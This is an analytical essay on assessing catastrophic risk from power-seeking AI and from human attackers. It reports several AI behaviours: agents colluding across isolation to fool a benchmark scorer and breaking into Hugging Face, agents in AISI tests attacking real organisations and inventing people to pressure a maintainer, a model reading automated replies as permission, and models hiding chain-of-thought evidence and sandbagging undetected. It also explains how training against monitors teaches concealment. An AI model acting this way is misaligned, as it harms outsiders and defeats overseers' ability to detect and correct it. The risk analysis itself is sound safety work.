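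The proof covers agents that choose perfectly and goals drawn from a very wide range. Developers train systems on millions of examples, including examples of stopping when asked, rather than drawing goals at random, and the result is an imperfect mixture of habits. The proof therefore makes the second step plausible, but the rest of the argument depends almost entirely on the fourth step, which is a claim about how well training works.

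The philosopher Joe Carlsmith turned the argument into a risk chain in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, which he completed in 2021. Each of his probabilities assumes that the conditions above it hold.

| Condition, by 2070 | Carlsmith's probability |
|---|---|
| Building highly capable AI systems that plan and understand their situation becomes possible and affordable | 65% |
| People have strong incentives to build them | 80% |
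| Systems that won't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that would but still look attractive to use | 40% |
| Some systems in use seek power and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
| This grows until humanity has permanently lost control | 40% |
| The loss of control is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

The product is about 5 per cent, and Carlsmith later raised his overall estimate to more than 10 per cent. Someone who thinks the AI systems of 2026 make the first two conditions nearly certain would get about 10 per cent from the other four. These are one careful person's judgements, and they are mainly useful for showing where people disagree. A critic who accepts the first two conditions may put the third at 5 per cent because training seems to work fairly well, while a pessimist may put it at 90 per cent.

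### Does a catastrophe need an AI agent?

One objection is that focusing on agency leaves out simpler dangers. Shah and colleagues give the example of an AI system that runs a power grid, doesn't know that a line needs maintenance, and overloads it. Harm can also come from how systems interact. In May 2010, automated trading helped drive American share prices down sharply and then most of the way back up within about half an hour, though the programs had nothing like a plan. People can also misuse an AI system that has no agency.

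This is a good reason to keep misuse, mistakes and structural risks in the analysis, but it doesn't refute the power-seeking argument. Agency matters for the narrower purpose of predicting what a system will do when a defence blocks it. Unlike an overloaded power line, a goal-directed system might look for another route. This is one reason Shah and colleagues think AI mistakes are much less likely to cause severe harm than misuse or misalignment.

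The engineer Eric Drexler made a different objection in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He argued that advanced AI could consist of many separate services, each with a limited task, such as translating a document or designing a part. Such a service stops when its task is done and needs no long-term goals of its own, so the first step of the power-seeking argument would fail even if the services together could do everything a superintelligence could.

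Drexler's proposal remains a coherent way to build AI, but the industry has mostly sold general-purpose systems that work for hours or days with little supervision, because customers want to hand over whole projects. Limiting an AI's task also protects less than it seems to, because it doesn't necessarily limit how the AI completes the task. In the incidents of July 2026, each AI agent had one narrow assignment and a fixed budget, and some attacked outside organisations to complete it. However, those agents were copies of general-purpose systems, so the incidents don't show that a system trained only to translate would do anything similar.

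### Starting from the system

An analyst modelling a terrorist attack can start from a list of past attackers and their methods, but hardly any such list exists for AI systems acting alone. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto et al., 2025) starts from the system's own features. As Jackson and colleagues summarise it, the method sorts these features, or "aspects", into four categories. Capabilities are what the system can do, and domain knowledge is what it knows about. Affordances are what its surroundings let it do, such as sending email or running programs. Impact domains are the parts of the world where the harm would occur.

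The assessor goes through the categories in turn and asks, for each aspect, whether a lack of it would block the harm, how it combines with others, and what could go wrong if the system is good or bad at it. For example, a hypothetical coding assistant with internet access may publish a faulty program by accident if it is bad at security. If it is very good at security, it may be able to break into a server that holds something it needs. A list of familiar attack scenarios might include the break-in but miss the faulty program.

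The assessor next traces each pathway forwards from an aspect to a harm, then backwards from a harm to the aspects that would make it possible. Working forwards, the assessor might go from the assistant's coding skill and internet access to a corrupted software package, then to the companies that install it, then to a hospital that can't open its records. Working backwards from the hospital, the assessor may find a route that needs no hacking, such as the assistant deleting a database that it has permission to edit.

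Finally, the assessor places each risk in a band instead of giving it a single figure, records the assumptions behind the band, and collects the bands in a report card. A workbook guides assessors through the procedure. When no failure data exist, a band reflects the uncertainty better than a precise number does. However, bands widen quickly when the assessor multiplies them, as do the ranges in any risk chain.

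Jackson and colleagues call the method robust and defensible, though Wisakanto co-wrote their paper. The method's clearest strength is that it makes an assessor look at parts of the system that nobody has yet worried about. It can't supply the propensity figure that most pathways need, which has to come from observing what systems do.

### The Hugging Face attack

In July 2026 a large group of OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Two researchers from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, a safety research group, spent six days at OpenAI examining the records. They published their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026).

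OpenAI had been running a hacking benchmark on tens of thousands of agents at once. Each agent had to break into a test program through one specified flaw and was told that other methods would fail. The benchmark's creators estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the programs can't be broken into that way. Agents with impossible tasks began looking for ways to cheat. They were supposed to be isolated from one another, but about 1,200 found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 later joined the attack.

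About 95 per cent of the agents involved were copies of an unreleased research model, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had switched off Sol's cyber classifiers, the filters that normally block dangerous hacking. OpenAI told the investigators that it had never intended to release the research model to the public. They understood that the model had not been trained to comply with every request or built to misbehave.

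Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. Early accounts, including The Decoder's, had reported that the agents broke in to steal the benchmark's solutions. Of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, 97 showed an interest in the scorer and 89 in finding solutions. When the analysis assigned each agent one main motive, about 60 were after the scorer and about 30 were after solutions or other agents' records.

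These counts are less reliable than they look. The investigators had too much material to read, so they used copies of GPT-5.6 Sol to sort it, and they had no time to check the motive labels carefully. Sol was also one of the two models that took part in the attack. Wijk and colleagues warn that it tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent it was reading about, and that they can't rule out deliberate deception.

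The agents had already worked out how to produce the answers, but they also wrongly believed that a second check would examine how they had got them. As far as the investigators could tell, OpenAI used no such check, so the agents could have got full marks by submitting what they had. An analyst who knew their goal and assumed that they understood their situation would have predicted no attack. The US Department of Homeland Security made the same point about terrorists, arguing that a model must include the consequences an attacker *expects*.

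Many agents wrote that Hugging Face was outside the scope of their task, and some questioned whether joining in was ethical, but this seldom changed what they did. One agent refused to take part. Another continued but avoided deleting or restarting the company's machines. An agent also vetoed a proposal to email the owner of a private dataset, calling it manipulation of a real person. Hardly any agents considered alerting a human, and none tried to.

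Estimates of the agents' propensity depend on which agents are counted. More than 90 per cent of the 533 agents active on the message board at the height of the attack joined it. But if OpenAI launched 20,000 agents, the low end of "tens of thousands", the 700 are 3.5 per cent of the total. The higher figure describes agents that had already looked for a way to cheat and found hundreds of others doing the same. The lower figure includes agents that had solvable tasks and never faced the temptation to cheat. Neither figure is the model's propensity in general, so an assessment that quotes one should say which situation it describes.

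In a post on the blog Planned Obsolescence, one of the investigators called the attack "a major warning shot". A reader suggested in reply that the system might simply be trying very hard to complete its task, and that communicating, hiding information or influencing the evaluator become useful ways to do that. This reading is sensible, and it is also what the power-seeking argument predicts on a small scale. Two-thirds of the 100 agents showed a broader interest in shared infrastructure or credentials, which help with many tasks. Self-preservation fits the record less well. Several agents agreed to experiments that were likely to ruin their own runs, because the results would help the others.

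### When several AI systems go wrong together

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan, Clifton et al., 2025) sorts failures among AI systems by the systems' goals and by whether people want the systems to cooperate. The Hugging Face records contain failures resembling each type.

| Type | What goes wrong | In the July incident |
|---|---|---|
| Miscoordination | Agents with compatible goals fail to act together well | Agents duplicated work, set off false alarms and acted on a bad forecast |
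| Conflict | Agents with different goals fail to cooperate | Agents pressed one another to give up their own chances, and impersonation led them to start signing messages |
| Collusion | Agents cooperate when people want them not to | The message board and the attack |

Collusion caused most of the damage, while the other two slowed the agents down. A company that improved its agents' teamwork to reduce miscoordination might therefore make collusion worse. One OpenAI researcher told the investigators that the agents had been trained to collaborate in certain cases. That training could explain some of what happened, but nobody has established this yet.

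The number of agents matters for AI systems in a way that it doesn't for human conspirators. If 1,000 isolated agents each have a 0.1 per cent chance of discovering a forbidden shortcut, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent. If they stay isolated, only the agents that discover the shortcut can use it, and on average there will be one. If they can communicate, all 1,000 may have it within hours. A cult like Aum had to recruit people one at a time and keep the secret from most of them, whereas copies of one AI system tend to respond to an invitation to conspire in the same way because they share the same training.

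For the same reason, an analyst shouldn't treat the 700 attackers as 700 separate pieces of evidence. Their attacks all followed from a few discoveries on one message board in one week, so the incident is closer to one case for estimating how often such attacks will happen.

### AISI's 122 runs

AISI had its own incident later that month. Its *Incident Report* (2026) describes a test of seven AI models on two simulated networks, where each agent had to solve a hacking challenge. In 10 of the 122 runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people or organisations on the live internet. In the worst case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to press the project's maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused. AISI has found no resulting harm.

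The developers' cyber classifiers were off, and AISI had left internet access on so that the agents could download tools. According to OpenAI, the instructions named the networks the agents were allowed to attack and several systems they were not, but didn't spell out how they could use the internet. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also led the agent to believe that it could not solve the challenge without going beyond those instructions. The mistake doesn't fully explain the misbehaviour, because agents also misbehaved in runs where they had everything they needed.

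Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. Incidents occurred in nine of Mythos 5's 43 runs (21 per cent), one of Sol's 35 (3 per cent) and none of the 44 runs by the five other models. A ranking of the models based on these figures would not be very reliable. Most of the actions came from one long effort by one agent, which also left behind public messages and usable accounts that later agents found and used. That one run may therefore have raised the count for the runs after it. The absence of incidents in the other models' 44 runs is also limited evidence. Even if those runs were independent and the five models alike, a true incident rate as high as 6.6 per cent would produce no incidents about one time in 20.

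AISI can't yet say when the agent understood that its targets were real, and its analysis so far is mixed. If the agent thought the maintainer was part of the exercise, the episode is closer to what Shah and colleagues call a mistake. If it knew he was a real person, the episode is misalignment in the full sense. The maintainer would have received the same messages either way, but the two explanations predict different behaviour outside tests.

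### Two verdicts on GPT-6 Astra

AISI then built a simulation in which agents could do similar things without reaching real people. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), AISI tested GPT-6 Astra before its public release, with the cyber classifiers off. AISI was looking for supply-chain attacks, which corrupt software that other people will install. Astra completed one in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and none for GPT-5.5.

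OpenAI's safety report, the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), concludes that Astra is *better* aligned than Sol. The table compares some of the report's results with AISI's. OpenAI ran these tests without the outer layer of safeguards that protects the public product.

| Test | Run by | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tried to get round a safety reviewer that had blocked an action | OpenAI | 5% | 0% |
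| Worked round a warning or an access barrier in an office task | OpenAI | 64% | 19% |
| Attacked a planted shortcut during a very hard hacking task | OpenAI | 55.4% | 0% |
| Followed improper instructions on a simulated message board | OpenAI | 52% | 0% |
| Completed an unauthorised supply-chain attack | AISI | 6.3% | 29.2% |

The gap between the models may partly reflect capability rather than propensity, because AISI's headline figure counts a run only if the agent finishes the attack, and Astra is much the better hacker. If both models attempted the attack in 30 per cent of runs, and Sol succeeded in a fifth of its attempts while Astra nearly always succeeded, the results would be close to AISI's. But Help Net Security also quotes AISI as finding that Astra carried out a range of unauthorised activities, including creating fake identities, at a higher rate, so skill probably doesn't explain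 the whole gap.

The situations may explain the rest. OpenAI created the planted-shortcut test after the Hugging Face attack. It says it did not train Astra on such traps, though its training does penalise cheating and unauthorised actions in general. Astra may have learned to leave a test's own machinery alone but not strangers' software. Its behaviour in AISI's simulation suggests that it distinguishes permitted from forbidden actions but interprets permission broadly. It often asked permission before attacking, which neither older model ever did. It sometimes took an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement as approval, even when it had noted that the reply was probably automated. When AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only listed, local systems were in scope, complete attacks still happened occasionally.

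Both verdicts can be true. "Better aligned" describes an average over situations, so it depends on which situations the testers include and how they weight them. OpenAI's results are the relevant ones for an office manager, but someone assessing the risk of catastrophe should give more weight to the rare situation in which the system does worst.

### When the system can tell that it is a test

AI systems may behave better when they know somebody is watching, as people do. Evaluation awareness is a system's recognition that it is being tested. AISI names it as the main limitation of its Astra simulation, because the model may have detected signs that the environment was artificial. OpenAI tracks a related behaviour it calls metagaming, in which a model reasons about how it will be graded, rewarded or monitored instead of only doing the task.

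AISI's 29.2 per cent could be too high or too low as a guide to real behaviour, and more runs of the same simulation wouldn't show which. A system may behave well only in the test, to get a good grade, or it may treat the test as a game and attack targets that it would leave alone if it treated them as real.

A clean result also counts for less. Suppose an analyst gives a 10 per cent chance that a system is harmful, meaning that it would misbehave in most real situations of some kind. A harmless system passes the test 95 per cent of the time, and a harmful one that doesn't recognise the test passes 20 per cent of the time. After a pass, the chance that the system is harmful falls to

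(0.1 × 0.2) ÷ (0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.95) ≈ 0.023

or 2.3 per cent. If a harmful system recognises half of all tests and then behaves as well as a harmless one, it passes 57.5 per cent of the time, and the chance falls only to 6.3 per cent. If it recognises every test, the pass is worthless and the chance stays at 10 per cent. The figures are invented, but the effect is general. As systems get better at spotting tests, the same spotless record supports a weaker conclusion.

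Testers can look for awareness in the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before acting, but this catches only what the model writes. OpenAI found that Astra has more control over its chain of thought than Sol and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers told Astra to underperform on purpose, it could do so undetected. Nobody has shown that it does this unprompted, but because monitoring can miss deliberate underperformance, finding nothing suspicious is only weak evidence that nothing is wrong.

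Real incidents partly avoid the problem because the targets exist, but they are still a poor sample. Both July incidents began inside a hacking test, so the agents had been told to attack *something*, and AISI reports no clear sign of similar activity outside testing. Such activity might be far less common in ordinary office work.

### From an unauthorised action to a catastrophe

The evidence from 2026 bears most directly on propensity. It is now hard to deny that some AI systems, given a difficult task and enough access, will deceive real people and attack real organisations that nobody told them to attack. Before 2026, a sceptic could say that AI systems lied and broke rules only in contrived laboratory scenarios. In Carlsmith's chain, the new evidence supports the claim that safe systems are harder to build than attractive ones.

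The evidence supports the later conditions much less. To cause a catastrophe, an AI system would have to operate for longer, gather far more resources, survive attempts to stop it, and do enormous harm. In the Hugging Face attack, most of the agents stopped at the same moment, early on 12 July, apparently because an outside process ended their runs, and the attack then faded. Nothing suggests that the agents had prepared for this. Neither July incident is known to have come near even California's relatively low threshold for a catastrophic risk.

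The records also don't show how far the agents would have gone. The investigation by Wijk and colleagues did not cover whether they would have done something much worse in other circumstances. One agent would not restart Hugging Face's machines, which suggests that the size of the harm made some difference to it, but one such case among 700 attackers is very little evidence.

The time people took to react is less reassuring. AISI contained its incident within about an hour of discovering it, but the behaviour had begun three days earlier. The agents on OpenAI's message board worked for more than two days before the attack reached its height. A more capable system would get further in the same time. The small damage in July is weak evidence that later incidents will also do little harm, because Aum's early attacks hurt nobody either, and its later ones killed people.

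### How developers reach an overall rating

Developers have to use all this to decide whether to release a system, and some publish a summary judgement of its misalignment risk, such as "low" or "very low". In 2025, for example, Anthropic's pilot report on Claude Opus 4 judged the risk that the model's own actions would contribute to a later catastrophe to be very low but not negligible. This judgement was based on an argument rather than a measurement. Anthropic argued that testing had found no consistent dangerous aims, that the model was not good enough at concealment to hide such aims well, and that monitoring and other checks covered the main routes to serious harm.

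A developer making such an argument might estimate a 5 per cent chance that a model has a dangerous aim, a 20 per cent chance that a model with such an aim could evade the monitors, and a 10 per cent chance that it would then find a way to cause a disaster. Multiplying these gives a risk of 0.1 per cent. But the second and third figures have to describe a model that has a dangerous aim and has already passed the tests, and such a model is probably better than average at concealment. If the true figures for it are 60 and 30 per cent, the risk is 0.9 per cent, nine times as high, with no difference in the developer's test results.

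OpenAI's case for Astra rests mainly on a comparison with Sol. The company replayed more than 54,000 coding tasks from its own staff and found about half as many serious warning flags for Astra. It says such behaviour is very rare overall and that the result is a better guide to use inside OpenAI than outside it. But the flags came from reading each model's chain of thought, and OpenAI also reports that Astra's reveals less. If two models each misbehaved 100 times, and reading their chains of thought caught 90 cases in one and 60 in the other, flags would fall by a third with no change in behaviour. Astra also did better in OpenAI's other tests, which measured actions directly, so the improvement is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

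OpenAI revised the report six days after publishing it, to stress that seeing no failures in a test doesn't establish that a system is reliable elsewhere. For example, a system that never misbehaves in 300 independent trials could still misbehave about 1 per cent of the time, or 10,000 times in a year with a million opportunities, though most of those incidents might be trivial. An assessor who gives a rating of "low" needs to say whether it refers to how often the system misbehaves or to the chance of a catastrophe, because a system can misbehave fairly often and still have only a tiny chance of causing a catastrophe.

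A rating also applies only under the conditions in which it was made. AISI once judged open internet access an acceptable risk in its hacking tests, and for earlier models it may have been right, but it admits that it didn't revisit the judgement quickly enough as the models improved. If a developer gives a system new tools, a longer time limit or a thousand copies of itself to work with, the opportunity changes and the old rating no longer applies, even if the model is the same.

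## Choosing measures to reduce the risk

To cause a catastrophe, an agent needs a motive, access to tools and an opportunity to use them. It then has to finish the attack before anyone detects and stops it, and the attack has to do enough damage. A measure can reduce the risk by targeting any of these five conditions. The table gives examples for human attackers and for an AI system that acts on its own.

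| Link | Human attackers | AI system as the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Motive | Keeping people out of violent movements | Alignment training |
| Access to tools | Screening orders for DNA | Withholding passwords, money and internet access |
| Opportunity | Guards, and fewer dangerous sites | Isolating the system or pausing it |
| Detection | Police intelligence | Monitoring its actions and reasoning |
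| Damage | Vaccines and food reserves | Backups and fast repair of software |

The right measure depends on the agent. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* recommends customer identity checks and stronger security to counter deliberate misuse, and better accountability and the study of past failures to reduce unintended harm. Identity checks would not stop a legitimate scientist from causing harm through carelessness.

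### Changing what people want

Programmes against radicalisation try to prevent people from embracing violence or persuade them to renounce it. They can affect cults and lone attackers, but not accidents. In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, Ćirković argues that totalitarianism radicalises a significant fraction of the people who would destroy civilisation, so opposing totalitarian movements would reduce the number of such people. He names the effect after an astrophysicist in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who sees Red Guards beat her father to death and later invites aliens to invade Earth.

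Ćirković cites scholars on the morbid ideology of such regimes, but his main example is fictional, and he gives no results from real deradicalisation programmes. Shoko Asahara, Ted Kaczynski, James Lee and the Columbine killers all grew up in democracies. Their backgrounds are weak evidence against him, because outsiders know much less about would-be mass killers in closed societies.

Even a successful programme might do little against a very powerful and easily used weapon. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Bostrom uses the term "apocalyptic residual" for people who would destroy civilisation even if they would suffer greatly for it. He suggests that halving their number might cut the risk from such a weapon by only 5 or 10 per cent, because nobody knows how many people would have to use it before civilisation collapsed.

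Suppose that 10,000 people are willing to use it, and that the number needed is equally likely to fall in each of four bands: 1 to 10, 10 to 100, 100 to 1,000, and 1,000 to 10,000. Cutting the willing to 5,000 prevents a collapse only if the number needed is between 5,000 and 10,000. If the probability is spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, the risk falls by

log₁₀(10,000 ÷ 5,000) ÷ 4 ≈ 0.075

or 7.5 per cent. The result is very different when attacks are hard. If ten groups a year each have a one in 10,000 chance of success, the yearly risk is about 0.1 per cent, and persuading five of them to give up halves it. Prevention is therefore worth most before the technology becomes easy to use.

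A more radical idea is to change people biologically. In *Unfit for the Future*, Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu argue that the dangers of climate change and terrorism justify exploring both moral bioenhancement, which would use drugs or other biological means to make people more moral, and cognitive enhancement, which would improve their thinking. Torres (2017) replies in *Moral bioenhancement and agential risks* that moral bioenhancement could reduce the threat from some malicious agents but make others more dangerous. For example, greater empathy might restrain someone who wants revenge but strengthen the resolve of a negative utilitarian who wants to end all suffering.

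Torres concludes that such treatment should be either compulsory or unavailable to the public. People planning mass murder would be unlikely to join a voluntary programme. But a compulsory one would require a government with the power to medicate everyone and decide what counts as moral.

Making people somewhat less selfish might not help much. Bostrom imagines an action that saves each person who takes it a small share of their income but devastates civilisation if half the world takes it. He thinks a saving of less than 1 per cent might tempt that many people. If moral improvement raised the saving needed to tempt them from 1 to 2 per cent of income, it would avert disaster only when the saving was between those figures. He is more hopeful about cases where only a few states have the dangerous technology, because a change of attitude in two or three governments could make a large difference.

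Cognitive enhancement might prevent some accidents, but it would also make attackers more competent, and incompetence was a major cause of Aum Shinrikyo's failures. Torres has also doubted that greater intelligence prevents mistakes, because humans are the cleverest species and have caused climate change. But other animals never had the power to make such a mistake, so the comparison doesn't show whether cleverer people would make fewer errors with the same technology.

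Screening for malevolent traits is more practical for a few sensitive jobs than for a whole population. Bostrom points out that a new biological technology may at first be usable only by specialists in a particular kind of laboratory. Closer vetting of applicants to these laboratories could keep destructive people from using the technology for its first few years, while governments prepare other defences. Tests for malevolent traits are still unreliable, but wrongly rejecting an applicant does less harm than wrongly imprisoning someone, so a laboratory can tolerate more false alarms than a court. An attacker could respond by concealing their views or recruiting someone who has already passed the screening.

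### Keeping tools out of reach

Many biologists order DNA from companies that make it to specification. Under synthesis screening, the company checks the order for dangerous sequences and confirms that the customer has a legitimate reason to want the DNA. This could stop a small group that can't make its own DNA, but it would do little to stop a state with its own equipment or prevent an accident in a laboratory that already holds a dangerous organism.

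The Singapore Consensus, a statement of research priorities (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), recommends screening commercial DNA orders worldwide. Bostrom would go further by having a small number of closely monitored providers make DNA as a service, so that people could not simply buy their own synthesis machines. Neither proposal includes a measurement of how many attacks screening would prevent.

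The main reason for worldwide coverage is that attackers adapt. Suppose that 90 per cent of suppliers screen orders and that they catch 95 per cent of dangerous ones. An attacker who picks a supplier at random has an 85.5 per cent chance of being refused, but one who knows which suppliers don't screen can order from them without being refused. Better software at the companies that already screen would not stop the second attacker until the remaining 10 per cent also screened.

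AI developers can restrict access too. Shah and colleagues propose limiting models with dangerous capabilities to vetted users and uses, training the models to refuse harmful requests, and monitoring for misuse. They also propose letting fewer employees access a model's weights, the files needed to run a copy of it. They would prefer to remove the dangerous capability altogether, but report that nobody has found a reliable way to do so.

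OpenAI took this approach with GPT-6 Astra, the first model it rated Critical for cyberattacks. Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) that only a small group of testers would get its full hacking abilities. OpenAI began releasing the model to selected organisations on 3 September and planned to extend it to paying ChatGPT users within days, in a version that refuses advanced hacking requests. This lets the company sell the model widely while withholding the abilities that worry it most, as long as people can't get around the refusals.

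Anthropic's Mythos models pose a harder problem. *System Card: Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5* (2026) states that without safeguards Mythos 5 could significantly help well-resourced attackers, although Anthropic judged that it had not crossed the company's threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons. These attackers are also the most able to steal a model, pose as legitimate customers or build something similar themselves.

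People who can't get a restricted model can wait for one with public weights. Bengio and colleagues estimate that such models are three to 12 months behind the best closed ones, depending on the capability, so by their estimate, restricting a model in September 2026 would keep comparable abilities from the public until some time between December 2026 and September 2027. They also judge that users can remove the safeguards on public models fairly easily. The hardest safeguard to remove is filtering dangerous material out of the data before training. Restricting a model only postpones attacks unless defenders use the delay to repair software. New models can help them find flaws to repair, having increased the number that people find in some critical programs by more than 1,000 per cent.

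Bostrom makes a similar argument for technology in general, which he calls "differential technological development". He argues that governments and scientists should slow dangerous technologies and speed up protective ones, so that the protection arrives first. For example, he would discourage cheaper methods of enriching uranium and promote better monitoring of disease outbreaks. This requires some ability to predict where research will lead. Ćirković proposes mapping possible technologies and their connections to find the dangerous ones in advance. Such a map would help policymakers, but attackers could also use it to find dangerous technologies.

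### Removing the opportunity

Guards, locks and laboratory containment all reduce an agent's opportunity to do harm. Containment protects against careless staff as well as thieves. Closing a site or destroying a stock of weapons removes an opportunity completely, whereas a guard may only send the attacker to another target.

Timing matters most in a spoiler attack, such as sabotage of a mission to deflect an asteroid. Kallenborn and Ackerman recommend extra security when a delay would be fatal, secrecy about critical mission details, and checks for insiders who show extreme hatred of humanity. They note that NASA, as a mainly civilian agency, is unlikely to emphasise security as much as a military agency does.

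States are much harder to shut out, but a defence can make an attack pointless. By the mid-1960s, both the United States and the Soviet Union could expect to have enough nuclear weapons left after a surprise attack to retaliate. Submarines were particularly useful because an attacker was unlikely to destroy them all at once. Bostrom reports that nuclear strategists widely believe this ability to retaliate made the Cold War more stable. He also reports that American war plans had earlier favoured striking first in a crisis much more strongly.

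If a country had enough missiles in hardened silos, some could survive an attack, but that many missiles might also let it destroy its rival's weapons first. The rival could therefore see this defence as preparation for war. An analyst assessing such a defence has to consider how the rival would interpret it as well as how well it would work.

### Detection and the vulnerable world

Police can stop an attack if they learn that it is being prepared. Kallenborn and Ackerman want intelligence or police agencies to have specialists in groups that might seek human extinction. The specialists would monitor openly omnicidal terrorists, omnicidal factions within other terrorist groups, and organisations that hope to bring about the apocalypse but have not used violence. Kallenborn and Ackerman acknowledge that watching peaceful groups may conflict with freedom of religion and speech. But a unit that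 ignored peaceful groups would have missed Aum in its early years.

Bostrom considers what might happen if attacks became so easy that ordinary policing could not keep up. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed), but the urn may contain a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. His vulnerable world hypothesis is that continued technological development will eventually make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states can't reliably prevent serious crimes by individuals, the world can't reliably solve global problems, and people's motives vary widely. He defines devastation as an event at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half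 in global output that lasts over a decade.

He regards the truth of the hypothesis as an open question and divides the possible vulnerabilities into four types.

| Type | What goes wrong | Bostrom's example | Main remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mass destruction becomes easy for individuals or small groups | Nuclear bombs made from glass, metal and a battery | Preventive policing |
| 2a | Powerful actors have strong incentives to use destructive technology | A nuclear first strike that prevents retaliation | Global governance |
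| 2b | Very many people have incentives to do slight damage that adds up | Much more severe global warming | Global governance and ordinary regulation |
| 0 | A technology carries a hidden risk of accidental devastation | A physics experiment that destroys the planet | More caution, if everyone exercises it |

A miscalculation before the Castle Bravo nuclear test of 1954 illustrates Type 0. American scientists predicted an explosion of between four and eight megatons, but the bomb exploded with a force of 15 megatons because they had overlooked the contribution of one form of lithium. In the 1940s, their predecessors had calculated that a nuclear explosion would not ignite the atmosphere, and fortunately they were right.

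For Type 1, Bostrom thinks deterrence would fail. If one person in a million were willing to destroy a city whatever the punishment, the world would have about 8,000 such people. He therefore describes a "High-tech Panopticon", in which everyone wears a device with cameras and microphones, AI analyses the recordings, and officers intervene when it finds something suspicious. He calculates that the system would cost about $140 per person a year, or less than 1 per cent of world output.

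He suggests that, after several cities had been destroyed, the public might accept imprisoning 100 innocent people for every genuine plotter. With 8,000 plotters, that would mean 800,000 innocent prisoners. Even if the system caught every plotter, it could wrongly flag no more than one person in 10,000 without exceeding this ratio.

Surveillance within one country wouldn't be enough if a plotter could move to another, so Bostrom argues that some vulnerabilities would require global governance as well. A world institution could compel reluctant states to monitor their citizens, and could forbid governments to use a dangerous technology themselves. Domestic surveillance alone might make wars worse, because the bloodiest wars have depended on states that were good at raising taxes, conscripting soldiers and spreading propaganda.

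The most serious objection is that whoever held these powers would be a dangerous agent too. Bostrom accepts that surveillance could protect despots from rebellion, and that a world government captured by a harmful ideology might never allow anyone to try an alternative. According to Kallenborn and Ackerman, a government might introduce mass surveillance after a terrorist attack out of genuine concern and later lose control of it to authoritarians, or would-be dictators might use an attack as a pretext, as the Nazis used the Reichstag fire. Ćirković adds that creeping totalitarianism could radicalise more people, which would seem to justify still more surveillance.

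A simple calculation shows how the two dangers compare. Suppose that surveillance would prevent 90 per cent of attacks that could devastate civilisation, but would add a 0.1 per cent yearly chance of a permanent tyranny that is just as bad. It would reduce the total risk only if the yearly chance of such an attack exceeded

0.1 ÷ 0.9 ≈ 0.11

per cent. Kallenborn and Ackerman judge the present chance of existential terrorism to be extremely low, which would count against building the system now. Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, also doubts that the world is becoming more vulnerable in this way, and warns against relying too much on governance.

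Bostrom suggests that governments could develop the surveillance system in advance but use little of it until they need it, because a dangerous discovery might come with only days of warning and the system would take years to build. He admits that even a dormant system would make oppression more likely, and his paper doesn't conclude whether the benefits outweigh the dangers. The dormant system looks hard to justify today because there is so little evidence that a Type 1 vulnerability is close. Narrower measures, such as vetting laboratory staff and licensing equipment, would give some protection without the state watching everyone.

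### Limiting the damage

Measures that limit damage don't require the analyst to identify the attacker. A hospital with spare capacity treats victims of a terrorist attack, a laboratory leak or a natural outbreak in much the same way. Bengio and colleagues added societal resilience to their main areas of AI safety research in 2026 because the growing number of incidents had shown that prevention has gaps.

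Kallenborn and Ackerman make a narrower case for resilience, calling for backups for the most critical measures that protect humanity, such as extra seed banks and separate planetary defence tests by America's allies. A measure that exists in only one place, or has to work at one particular moment, is very vulnerable. A climate summit needs less protection, because governments can hold another a few weeks later. Good backups also give terrorists less reason to attack.

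They also warn that if governments responded to an attack with an engineered pathogen by halting synthetic biology research, scientists might lack the tools to deal with a worse natural pandemic later. Resilience therefore includes being able to respond to one attack without weakening defences against other dangers.

An adaptive attacker may destroy several backups at once or design a weapon that an existing vaccine doesn't stop. General capacity, such as the ability to develop new vaccines quickly, is harder to get around than a stockpile for one disease. Resilience may also stop a smaller disaster from leading to extinction. The evidence for these measures comes largely from ordinary emergencies, since nobody has been able to test them against a catastrophe that threatened all of humanity.

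### Restraining an AI system

Shah and colleagues propose two lines of defence against a misaligned AI system. The first is to train the system to behave as its developer intends, with help from other AI when people can't judge its work themselves. The second assumes this training has failed, so the developer treats the system as an untrusted insider, gives it only the access it needs, and monitors what it does.

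Alignment training is the only one of these measures that could make a system safe when nobody is monitoring it, but its success is hard to verify. GPT-6 Astra behaved better than its predecessor in OpenAI's tests but worse in the UK AI Security Institute's simulation. Containment doesn't depend on the system's goals, but both incidents of July 2026 began in test environments that agents could escape.

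Monitoring can also stop working if developers use it for training. Suppose that a system takes 100 harmful actions and a monitor catches and blocks 90 of them. The developer then penalises the system whenever the monitor catches it. Harmful actions fall to 20, but the monitor catches only five because the system has learned to hide the rest. Alarms have fallen by 94 per cent, but the number of harmful actions that succeed has risen from 10 to 15. Shah and colleagues warn of this effect and suggest that developers may want to keep the monitor out of training.

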